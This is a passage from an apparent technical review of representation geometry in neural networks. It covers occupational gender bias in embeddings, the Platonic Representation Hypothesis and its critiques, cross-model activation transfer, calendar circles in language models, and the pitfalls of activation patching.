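Embeddings of occupations can also be compared with independent data. In *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan measured how much closer the GloVe vector for each of 50 occupations was to words such as "she" and "sister" than to the male equivalents. This score correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation according to US labour statistics. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2018), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues compared embeddings from successive decades of the twentieth century and found that the associations shifted as the census figures did.

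Stereotypes could also produce these results. People's beliefs about who does which job follow the real figures to some extent, and Garg and colleagues found that embeddings also correlate with people's ratings of stereotypes.

To separate the two, a researcher needs all three correlations. Suppose the embeddings correlate at 0.7 with the census and 0.8 with stereotypes, and stereotypes correlate at 0.8 with the census. The correlation between embeddings and census once stereotypes are held fixed is

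(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.17

while the correlation between embeddings and stereotypes with the census held fixed is 0.56. In this invented case, the embeddings follow stereotypes, and their agreement with the census is mostly a by-product. Occupations that have changed quickly carry most of the information. Most veterinarians in the United States are now women, for example, but fifty years ago nearly all were men.

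A high correlation can also hide exaggeration. If the true shares of women in four jobs are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and a model treats them as 5%, 20%, 80% and 95%, the correlation is still 0.96.

Reporting bias complicates the measurement. Writers who mention a nurse usually reveal the nurse's sex through a pronoun, and most of those pronouns will be "she". But they are more likely to write "male nurse" than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention a trait when it is unusual, as in "green banana". An axis built from pronouns could therefore reflect the share of nurses who are women, while one built from "male" and "female" could place "nurse" nearer the male end. Caliskan and colleagues used mostly pronouns and words for relatives, which probably helped their results match the workforce data.

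### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If text has habits of its own, networks trained on photographs should not share them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks trained on different data are nevertheless converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall. The argument has four steps:

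1. Events in the world cause both images and sentences, so the two are different records of the same thing.
2. A network that learns which records occur close together ends up with vectors whose dot products equal their PMI, apart from a constant.
3. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one description, then images, descriptions and events all have the same PMI. Networks trained on either kind of record would therefore learn the same similarities.
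4. Larger networks trained on more tasks come closer to this ideal. Fewer representations can serve many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to contain the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

The second step is essentially the result that Levy and Goldberg proved for word2vec. The "platonic" representation in this argument is also a table of co-occurrence statistics, but for events instead of words. The hypothesis therefore relies on the same kind of explanation as the one that derives the month circle from word counts, and adds the claim that the statistics of words and images match those of the world.

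The third step is the weakest, as Huh and colleagues recognise. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description contains everything a person sees during a solar eclipse. The bananas are a more ordinary example, because a camera records their yellow every time, while writers don't always mention it. Huh and colleagues suggest that when records lose information, two networks will agree only to the extent that their data contain the same information. They also expect larger models to reflect the biases in their training data more accurately. For occupations, this would mean matching what people write more closely, which may differ from the census figures.

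Huh and colleagues draw their main evidence from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model, and the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Unrelated vectors would score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, and the highest score was 0.16, or an average of between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. They leave open whether this is a strong match with some noise or a weak match.

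They also calculated colour vectors from which colours occur near each other in a set of small photographs. These vectors had roughly the same layout as CIELAB and the vectors of language models. This is more direct evidence that the geometry reflects the world, since images contain no colour words. But engineers designed cameras and screens around human colour vision, so the agreement may be partly due to human eyes and not only to light.

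### Whether the agreement extends to detail

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with many more images to choose from. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million.

A small collection may contain only a few other cars to match with a photo of a car, so both models select them. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Comparing the ten nearest neighbours is therefore a far stricter test with 15 million items than with 1,024. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the fall in overlap to the larger collection. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable.

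But scale cannot be the whole explanation, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 even in the larger collections. Each kind of model therefore has a consistent fine structure, and the two structures differ. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, so the agreement is real, but it is mostly about broad categories.

Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and found that longer captions stopped helping at 100 to 250 words. The correlation between the two models' distances then reached 51% to 58% of the level for two vision models, but 77% to 85% within a single class. The higher figure within classes is in some tension with their conclusion that the models differ most in fine detail. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces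 Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) found that cosine similarities differed about three times as much between vision and text models as between two models of the same kind.

Researchers also disagree about whether language models still become more similar to vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia data and found that recent ones did not continue the earlier trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, blame the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of the picture. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a general-knowledge score and the overlap with a vision model was 0.46 for Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written for the purpose. The correlation was still 0.59 after a model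 shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions matters more than their length.

With good captions, the overlap rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. It was higher than the overlap between CLIP's image and text vectors, although training explicitly pushes those together. Arithmetic scores showed no significant link with the overlap. All these results come from samples of 1,024 pairs, so they concern the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues also accept.

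### Similarity between unrelated vectors

Some measures give high scores to networks that have nothing in common. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Park used to compare networks trained on city tasks. For two independent sets of random vectors, with n items and d dimensions, CKA is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.8 for 1,024 items and 4,096 dimensions. The effect is smaller for real activations because they concentrate in fewer directions, but wider models still get higher scores even when they are no more alike.

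Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify a second reason similarity scores are inflated. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belongs to which image, repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of layers, and counted only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled scores.

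After this correction, the convergence shown by CKA and similar measures largely disappeared. What remained was agreement about which items are nearest neighbours, without agreement about the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are close together. For images and text, the evidence for shared neighbourhoods is stronger than the evidence for shared distances.

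An untrained network is a useful control here too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems. The average CKA between models was 0.86 before training and 0.61 after it. Width may account for much of the higher value before training, but it does not explain why untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours (0.59 against 0.44). A high similarity between two language models is therefore weak evidence that training made them similar.

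### Captions, photographs and the people who made them

The choice of paired data can hide agreement as well as create it. A single caption is one of many that a person could have written, so its arbitrary details add noise. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) corrects for this noise, which changes how the models rank. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters matched vision models better than every language model with 7 billion. After the correction, it fell behind the Pythia models on a set of video captions. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) likewise found that averaging over several images or captions strengthens the match.

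He and colleagues also altered the inputs. The match survived changes that affected only an image's appearance, but collapsed when they removed objects from the image or scrambled the caption's word order. The match must therefore depend on what the image and caption depict, not on superficial properties of the files.

A picture and its caption can easily depict the same thing, though, when someone wrote the caption while looking at the picture. People also choose what to photograph. They take many pictures of weddings, dogs and famous buildings and few of the undersides of tables, and they write about the same subjects. *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (2025) gives the human origin of both images and text as a reason networks can align them at all. That origin is also a reason to doubt the Platonic reading, because two networks could have similar representations of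 what people find worth recording without either having an accurate model of the rest of the world.

According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), people who write captions also tend to leave out positions, counts, negations and what will happen next, and collecting more captions does not fix this. For example, someone captioning a picture of a boy throwing a ball would rarely add that the ball will come down.

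Researchers have only partial controls for these shared origins. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that fully independent training data is not feasible for current large models. Its untrained networks showed almost no similarity, which rules out network design as the cause, but the choices of photographers and writers could still be responsible. A stronger test would pair images that no one composed, such as those from satellites or fixed wildlife cameras, with text generated from instrument readings. The networks would also have to be trained on such data, since a network trained on holiday photos reflects the photographers' choices.

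Even if the match survives these tests, a philosophical objection remains. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that embeddings from different kinds of data share a structure, but sees no good reason to infer a deeper reality from it. Huh and colleagues speak of knowledge of the distribution of events, but don't explain what it would mean for a network to have it.

### Plato's Key

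Language models' representations are far more similar to one another than to those of vision models. In *Plato's Key* (November 2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues showed that one language model can often use another's activations. They gave a recipient model a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is", then replaced its activation at "Germany" with a converted version of a donor model's activation at "France". The transfer counted as a success if the recipient answered "Paris".

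The conversion was

ẑ = μ_B + sR(z − μ_A)

where z is the donor's activation, and μ_A and μ_B are the average activations of the donor and the recipient. R is a rotation, which may include a reflection, and s is a single number that adjusts the overall size. Cheng and colleagues calculated R by Procrustes analysis from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall, then tested it on other subjects. In all, they used 8,800 facts about 16 relations, such as capitals and authors.

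Converted activations had a median success rate of 41% across 20 pairs drawn from 12 models. Pasting in the recipient model's own activation for "France" worked 55% of the time, so the converted activation did about three-quarters as well. Random and shuffled rotations succeeded at most 2.2% of the time.

A rotation preserves distances and angles, so these must already have been similar in the two models. More flexible conversions rarely did better. The best of them beat the rotation in 4 of the 20 pairs and lost to it in 3. Converting an activation through a third model kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy, as expected if all the models share one layout. The donor's activation also let the recipient answer 18% of questions about facts that the recipient had stored but failed to recall. In those cases, the donor's activation helped the recipient look up the fact but did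 not supply it.

Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, takes this result as confirmation of the hypothesis. The result is strong evidence for half of the hypothesis, that language models arrive at similar geometries. The experiment does not test the other half, that the shared geometry is a model of reality, because all the models learned from large and overlapping collections of human text.

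We would expect the same result from word statistics alone. The formula for word embeddings fitted to a co-occurrence table shows that two sets fitted to the same table can differ only by a rotation. The same seems to hold approximately for language models. McCann (2026) found that independently trained transformers differ by essentially a random rotation, and that one Procrustes fit is enough to transfer steering vectors between them. The post *Features of SAEs are universal* reports the rotation in nine small Pythia models trained on the same text and differing only in their random seed. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated text embeddings from one model to another without matched examples, even when the models had different training sets. However, different sets of English text still share most of their word statistics, including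 those for green bananas.

If every model learned the same mistake from its training text, that mistake would make their geometries more alike. Agreement between models is therefore evidence about the world only to the extent that their sources are independent. Park's small networks came closer to independence because each learned from different questions about the same cities.

For language models, researchers could train the recipient on ordinary text and the donor on the forged corpus, which surrounds Marseille with Baltic words but keeps its rail times accurate. They would fit the rotation on other cities and then use it to convert the donor's activation for Marseille. If the result were close to the recipient's own activation for Marseille, the shared geometry would reflect the location implied by the rail times, whereas a result near Gdańsk would mean that it reflects which words appear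 together.

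## Intervening on activations to see whether the geometry is used

GPT-2 arranges the days of the week and the months in order around circles, but it still can't count forward through either. Engels and colleagues gave it 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and it completed 8 correctly, compared with 7 expected from guessing. On 144 similar prompts about months, it got 10 right, compared with 12 expected from guessing.

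A shape could be present in a network's activations without being used. Suppose a network represents each weekday by nine numbers. The first two give the day's position on a circle, and the other seven are 0 except for a single 1 that identifies the day. A probe would recover the circle perfectly, but if the later layers read only the last seven numbers, erasing the circle would not affect the output. Training could still leave the circle there, since word statistics alone can produce one. Engels and colleagues mention a real example from GPT-2, where the numbers from 0 to 100 lie along a U-shaped curve that, according to an earlier study, has no causal role.

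An activation intervention can detect an idle shape, meaning one the later layers don't use. In the nine-number network, we could change the first two numbers from Monday's to Thursday's and leave the other seven alone. If the circle is idle, the answer to "two days from Monday" stays Wednesday. If the answer changes to Saturday, the later layers must be using the circle, because nothing else differs. A probe can't show this because it replaces the network's later layers with the researcher's formula.

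### Patching the circle of days

Larger models can do the calendar tasks at least in part. Mistral 7B completed 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B completed 29 and 143. Both did no better than chance when Engels and colleagues wrote the same problems as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

The researchers intervened at the token for the starting day. They first reduced the activations there to five principal components and fitted a linear probe to predict two coordinates from them. The target for day k, counting Monday as 0, was (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), which puts Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). To change Monday to Thursday, they set the two coordinates to Thursday's point and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, in case the day was also encoded there.

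Ordinary activation patching would insert an activation from a real prompt about Thursday. This intervention inserts nothing from such a prompt, so its success cannot depend on anything in Thursday's activation except its position on the circle.

Engels and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the model's scores for the original and new answers. In the early layers, changing the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation, and usually more than replacing only the five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

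The probe's targets already lay on a circle, so the researchers repeated the test with the plane that their sparse autoencoder had found in ordinary text. They still had to fit the circle's orientation within that plane. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer led the old one by 2.01 in score, or odds of about 7 to 1, compared with 2.58, or 13 to 1, for the plane fitted to the task. The autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32 when applied two layers earlier, while the task-fitted plane from layer 8 had no effect there. The plane found in ordinary text therefore seems closer to whatever stays stable across the model's layers.

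So the later layers read the starting day from the circle. This doesn't show that they count by moving around it, because seven well-separated points can serve as labels in any arrangement. Engels and colleagues also placed the activation at many points inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. This result is consistent with both counting around the circle and picking the nearest of seven labels, since a network that did the latter would divide the disc into the same seven wedges.

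Engels and colleagues took Mistral's activations at layer 25 for the last token and subtracted everything that a regression could predict from the starting day alone or from the number of days alone. In what remained, the answers formed a clear circle. Small transformers trained only on modular addition are known to add by combining angles, using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Given the circle, Engels and colleagues suggested that the language models might do something similar.

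### August plus six is fourteen

Llama could work out "six months after August" by rotating half a turn around a circle of months, which leads directly to February. Or it could convert August to 8 and add 6, which gives 14 as an intermediate step. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found this intermediate 14 in Llama-3.1-8B.

They gave the model questions about months, weekdays and hours of the day, and plain sums such as "6+8=". For each task they searched for a small set of directions, at most 16, that carried one quantity. If some directions carry the starting month, copying that part of the activation from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, two months after October. For the calendar tasks, such swaps at the last token worked more than 95% of the time just before the feed-forward part of layer 18 (the part that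 processes each position separately). Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and swaps of the answer began to work almost perfectly. Layer 18 is therefore where the model combines the two inputs. The pattern for plain sums was much the same.

The researchers could not find a circle of answers at that layer. The circle of starting months was visible at the month's own token throughout, but a circular probe at the last token succeeded reliably only from layers 22 to 25.

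They then swapped activations between tasks. When they copied the answer directions from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February" regardless of the question. For months, this worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly without intervention, and it worked at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar tasks. When they copied from "six months after August" into a plain sum, Llama answered 14 or 114. Swaps in this direction produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, yet they led to different numbers, so the copied directions must encode more than a position on a twelve-month circle.

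The model's mistakes fit the same account. With January as month 1, Llama answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when it was more. Some of that drop comes from larger numbers, since the questions went up to 24 months ahead, but accuracy was only 68% even for sums up to 24. If Llama used rotation, it would handle "four months after November" as well as "four months after January". Llama often gets the sum right and fails at the last step. For month questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap into a plain sum still revealed the correct total 63% of the time.

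The arithmetic uses circles too, but not the calendar ones. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent each decimal digit of a number on its own circle, and that shifting a digit around its circle often changes the number as predicted. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The number 14 is at position 0 on the first, 4 on the next two and 14 on the last three. Layer 18 adds the two inputs on each circle separately, and together the results identify the sum.

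To test whether these circles affect the model's answers, the researchers fitted probes on plain sums only, then used them to steer the model on the calendar tasks. Setting the sum in "four months after March" to 6, for example, should change the answer from July to June. Across the tasks, the answers shifted to the intended targets, but the researchers had to enlarge the circles to about ten times their natural size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the company behind the study, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for that reason.

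Better evidence comes from individual neurons. Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, write strongly to the answer directions for addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. One of the 28 responds similarly to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June". Two others track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing them shifts the model's probability from the correct month to the neighboring months.

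The two studies are consistent if the circle of months holds the input and the output, while the counting happens elsewhere. Patching the circle at the word "August" would then work because later layers read the month from it. They then need the number 8, which they could get from any recognisable arrangement of twelve points. Engels and colleagues had already found a hint of this. At layer 18 of Llama 3 8B, the activations encoded whether the answer was an odd- or even-numbered month. A circle of period 2 would produce this pattern, since subtracting 12 from a sum does not change whether it is odd.

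Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forward, so Mistral could still be using rotation. They also did not work out how Llama gets from 14 to February. That step must use the length of the year somehow, and it might involve a calendar circle.

### One curve for activations and one for outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues studied the circle at the end of this process. They used the same model and much the same questions, but intervened at layer 28 of 32, at the last position before the answer. By then the model has computed the sum and the circle of answers has formed. Their experiments therefore test whether the arrangement of the answers controls the model's output, but not how the model reached those answers.

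They averaged the activations for each correct answer across 49 weekday questions and 84 month questions, then reduced the averages to 64 principal components. They then fitted a closed cubic spline, a smooth loop that passes exactly through every average.

The second curve describes the model's outputs. For each question, the model assigns a probability to each day, and the researchers put the remaining probability into a category called "other". They averaged these eight numbers in the same way and took the square root of each. Because the probabilities add up to 1, their square roots place each output on a sphere of radius 1. The straight-line distance between two such points, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. A second spline, kept on the sphere, joins the averages.

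The outputs also form a loop. Llama assigns more probability to the days next to the right one than to the other wrong days, so the output for Wednesday resembles those for Tuesday and Thursday. If it always split the remaining probability evenly among the six wrong days, every pair of days would be equally far apart and there would be no loop.

Across pairs of points, distance along the activation curve correlated with distance along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distance between activations correlated less strongly, at 0.89 and 0.53 respectively. If both curves were perfect circles with evenly spaced points, the straight-line correlation would be about 0.98, so 0.53 implies that the month curve winds a good deal. For two open curves, one for letters and one for people's ages, the correlations were both 0.999 using distance along the curve, but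 0.71 and 0.36 using straight-line distance.

### From Tuesday to Friday

These correlations involve no intervention. To intervene, Wurgaft and colleagues marked 50 points on a path from one day's average activation to another's. They inserted the activation at each point into the model's runs on 16 different questions, let the runs finish, and averaged the outputs for that point.

Along the curve from Tuesday to Friday, the model at first answers "Tuesday" to all the questions. As the activation moves, probability shifts to Wednesday, then Thursday, and finally Friday. On the straight path, probability tends to jump from Tuesday to Friday without settling on the days between, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes get more probability than any single day.

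A simplified model of the last few layers explains the jump. Suppose each day's score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so that scores change evenly along a straight path, and suppose the scores at the two ends are these:

| | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At Tuesday's average | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| At Friday's average | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Halfway along the straight path | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

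If we ignore the other days, at the halfway point the model gives 41% each to Tuesday and Friday and 9% each to Wednesday and Thursday. At Wednesday's average, where the scores might be 6, 10, 6 and 3, it gives Wednesday 96%.

The jump depends on how steeply the scores fall away from the right day. If Tuesday through Friday scored 10, 9, 5 and 1 at Tuesday's average and the reverse at Friday's, Wednesday and Thursday would lead at the halfway point, and even the straight path would visit the days in order. Engels and colleagues found that the answer follows the angle on the disc in Mistral, which implies this milder behaviour. The curve in Llama's later layers evidently bends through more than two dimensions, and following it gives a different result from taking the straight path.

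Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each output was from the nearest point on the output curve. For an output p and a natural output q, the distance is −log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …), which is 0 when the two are identical. They added up this distance along each path and averaged the totals over pairs of days, which gave 0.34 for steering along the curve and 0.93 for steering in a straight line. For months the figures were 0.36 and 1.09. Letters and ages showed a similar gap, and overall the straight paths departed from natural outputs by 2.8 times as much. However, straight-line steering also replaced the whole activation, while curved steering replaced only its 64 main components.

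The same method works on a grid of words that the model learned only from its prompt. Steering along one axis of the grid barely changes the position along the other.

### Working backwards from the outputs

Other paths might produce the same outputs as the curved one, so its success doesn't show that the curve is special. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore ran the test in reverse. They took 20 points along the output curve, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce them. The search started from a straight line, and its objective did not include the activation curve.

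Many different activations can give the same eight probabilities. The search could move in 32 dimensions, all principal components of the natural activations, so it could have found paths well away from the curve. Instead, its paths mostly bent towards the curve. The researchers scored each path by R², treating its distance from the curve as the error. The search's paths scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, while straight lines between the same endpoints scored 0.42 and 0.32. For ages, the search reached only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line.

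The curve therefore leaves about a quarter of the variation in the weekday and month paths unexplained. Wurgaft and colleagues call the two geometries "alternate views of the same underlying conceptual organization", which is a stronger claim than an R² of 0.75 requires. Still, the result would be hard to explain if the curve had nothing to do with the outputs.

When questions asked about up to 20 days ahead, the larger Llama 3.1 70B became less certain, and its average activations for different ranges of days formed a stack of circles, roughly a bent cylinder. Steering around any of the first three circles still produced the days in order, but the probabilities were more spread out on each successive circle.

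### Curves for an estimated average

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about uncertainty. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution, such as "533,460,689,432", and looked at its predictions for the next number. After about 100 numbers, the predictions had roughly the same average and spread as the distribution. The researchers call the estimate implicit in the activations a "belief". The activations traced a smooth curve, which they call a belief manifold, when they varied the average from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, and another when they varied the spread with the average fixed at 500.

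The steering test resembles the one for weekdays. The researchers averaged the final layer's activations for 300 and for 700, then moved in a straight line from the first average towards the second. When the predictions centred on 500, their spread was far wider than 100. Moving along the curve shifted the average prediction and kept the spread close to 100.

In theory the straight line should have worked, because averaging the log-probabilities of two normal distributions with the same spread gives another midway between them, also with that spread, and scores at the final layer come close to averaging this way. The straight line presumably fails because the model gives very unlikely numbers more probability than a normal distribution would, which flattens the average. The curvature here may therefore reflect how the model's predictions differ from a normal distribution.

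This experiment also shows that being able to read the average from activations with probes doesn't guarantee that the probe directions will steer it well. Probes that told the different averages apart reached 99% accuracy at one of the last layers, but pushing an activation along the difference between the probe directions for 300 and 700 again widened the predictions. Sarfati and colleagues did better by fitting a probe for each average and gradually changing the direction of the push from one probe to the next, though this preserved the spread only between about 300 and 500.

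However, Llama also makes wide predictions without steering when the evidence conflicts. When the list's average switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predicted average moved quickly, but the spread grew at first and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Llama therefore left the curve of constant spread on its own. Steering in a straight line may sometimes imitate this state of uncertainty, in which case the output would be natural for the model, even though it is unwanted.

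### Why the origin stays open

All of these experiments compare a model's activations with its own outputs, and training on the same text shaped both. A network trained on the forged corpus, where Marseille is consistently on the Baltic, could therefore score well on all of them even if its map is wrong.

The standard for a natural output has the same limitation, because Wurgaft and colleagues group the questions by correct answer but average the model's actual outputs, including errors. A path can therefore stay close to natural behaviour without being accurate. They say they did not study where the shared geometry comes from, but they consider their results consistent with the idea that a concept's structure constrains both activations and outputs.

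One of their examples shows that a network can use a shape that puts things in the wrong places. They trained a small network to predict video frames of a car rocking its way out of a valley. The network's activations for the car's positions form a closed loop, because it gives similar activations to the wall at one end of the track and the goal near the other. Steering the activations along the loop still moved the car smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames, while steering them along a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump. No text was involved, but the loop reflects how the network responds to the images, not the layout of the track.

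The part of Llama's month arithmetic that Feucht and colleagues traced seems to reflect text. Llama numbers the months from January, adds in base 10 and makes most of its mistakes when a sum passes December. The seasons have no first month, and nothing in the Earth's orbit favours counting in tens. Llama learned to work this way from how people write dates and numbers, though its circular representation of the months may have another source.

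## Checking whether the intervention produced the result

Suppose a researcher patches an activation into a model and the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday. The model still may not ordinarily use what the researcher patched in, because the new answer may depend on a state that the model might never reach on its own. The patch may switch on a pathway that ordinary inputs leave idle, or produce an activation unlike any natural one. If the researcher searched for the patch with the largest effect, the search may also have found a signal stronger than the model's own.

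### A pathway that ordinary inputs never use

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes the three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first value plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output is therefore x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second value could affect the output but is 0 for every input, so they call it dormant.

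We run the network on the input 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and try to make it behave as if the input were 5. An input of 5 would give (5, 0, 5). Copying the third value of (5, 0, 5) into (1, 0, 1) produces (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

Now we copy only the part of the activation that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds 4/√2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly without changing the third value, the only one that the network uses. It takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected value and adds half of it to the dormant one.

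Transformers have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 Small, the feed-forward part of each layer computes 3,072 hidden values and then compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used sentences such as one in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone whose name the model has to supply. The model answers "Mary". To find a direction that would change the answer to "John", they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer.

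The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, as a percentage of the original preference. At 100%, the model has no preference on average.

| What they patched | Feed-forward part of layer 8 | Activation passed on from layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
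| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The learned direction in the feed-forward part has a sizeable effect, yet replacing all of that part's values slightly strengthens the original answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the layer learned. They recommend patching the activation that passes from layer to layer, because earlier parts of the model cannot easily bypass it.

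The same mathematics helps explain why researchers can make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by editing a layer that apparently doesn't store the tower's location. The edit can create a new pathway in that layer.

### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusory. They apply the test from the table's second row to the third hidden value of the small network, which everyone agrees is the genuine route. Removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test.

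This result depends on the length of the remainder. The formula for patching along a direction assumes a length of 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45. Rescaling it to 1 makes the output 5 and removes the shortfall, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the shortfall larger. But the suspicious direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 when its disconnected part is removed and the remainder is rescaled. This is because the small network's output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), which is what remains of either direction once the disconnected part is removed. The example therefore shows how a dormant pathway works, but it can't show whether the test detects one.

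Their other objections concern the experiments. The learned direction in the feed-forward part made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. The 46.7% score measures a shift in the odds, and such a score can be high even when the probabilities barely change. If the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the remaining probability on "John", the score is about 50%, although "Mary" is still the more likely answer.

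In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues point out that this training may have found a direction that just makes the model output "Rome", and they ask for training on many examples and testing on new ones. The objection doesn't apply to the sentences about Mary and John, because that test used new names and sentence templates.

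Makelov and colleagues accept that the feed-forward part could contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that a patch along one direction would separate them. They think this is unlikely because their argument would predict such a pair in nearly every feed-forward part between two communicating parts of a model. Making the claim specific resolves much of the dispute. The patch is good evidence that a direction *can* change the answer, but the −8% counts against the claim that the model ordinarily relies on this layer for the names, whatever we call the direction.

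### Activations that no input would produce

Combining two natural activations can create an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that three common methods produced activations that departed from the natural ones: DAS, sparse autoencoders, and adding the average difference between two groups of activations.

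A departure from natural activations is harmless if it doesn't affect the computation that the claim is about. For example, later layers might respond only to whether a number is positive, so changing it from 3 to 8 would have no effect even if 8 never occurs naturally. A departure is pernicious if it triggers a computation that natural activations don't.

Their example is a network that answers "A" if any of three units is active, and "B" otherwise. The activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive. The result is 0 for both members of class A, and −1 and −2 for those of class B, so this unit is never active on natural inputs.

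To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 and switches on, while the other two stay off. The network therefore answers "A" through a unit that no real member of class A switches on. The second B activation also becomes an A, but through a unit that class A uses. A researcher who checked only the answers would count both interventions as equally successful.

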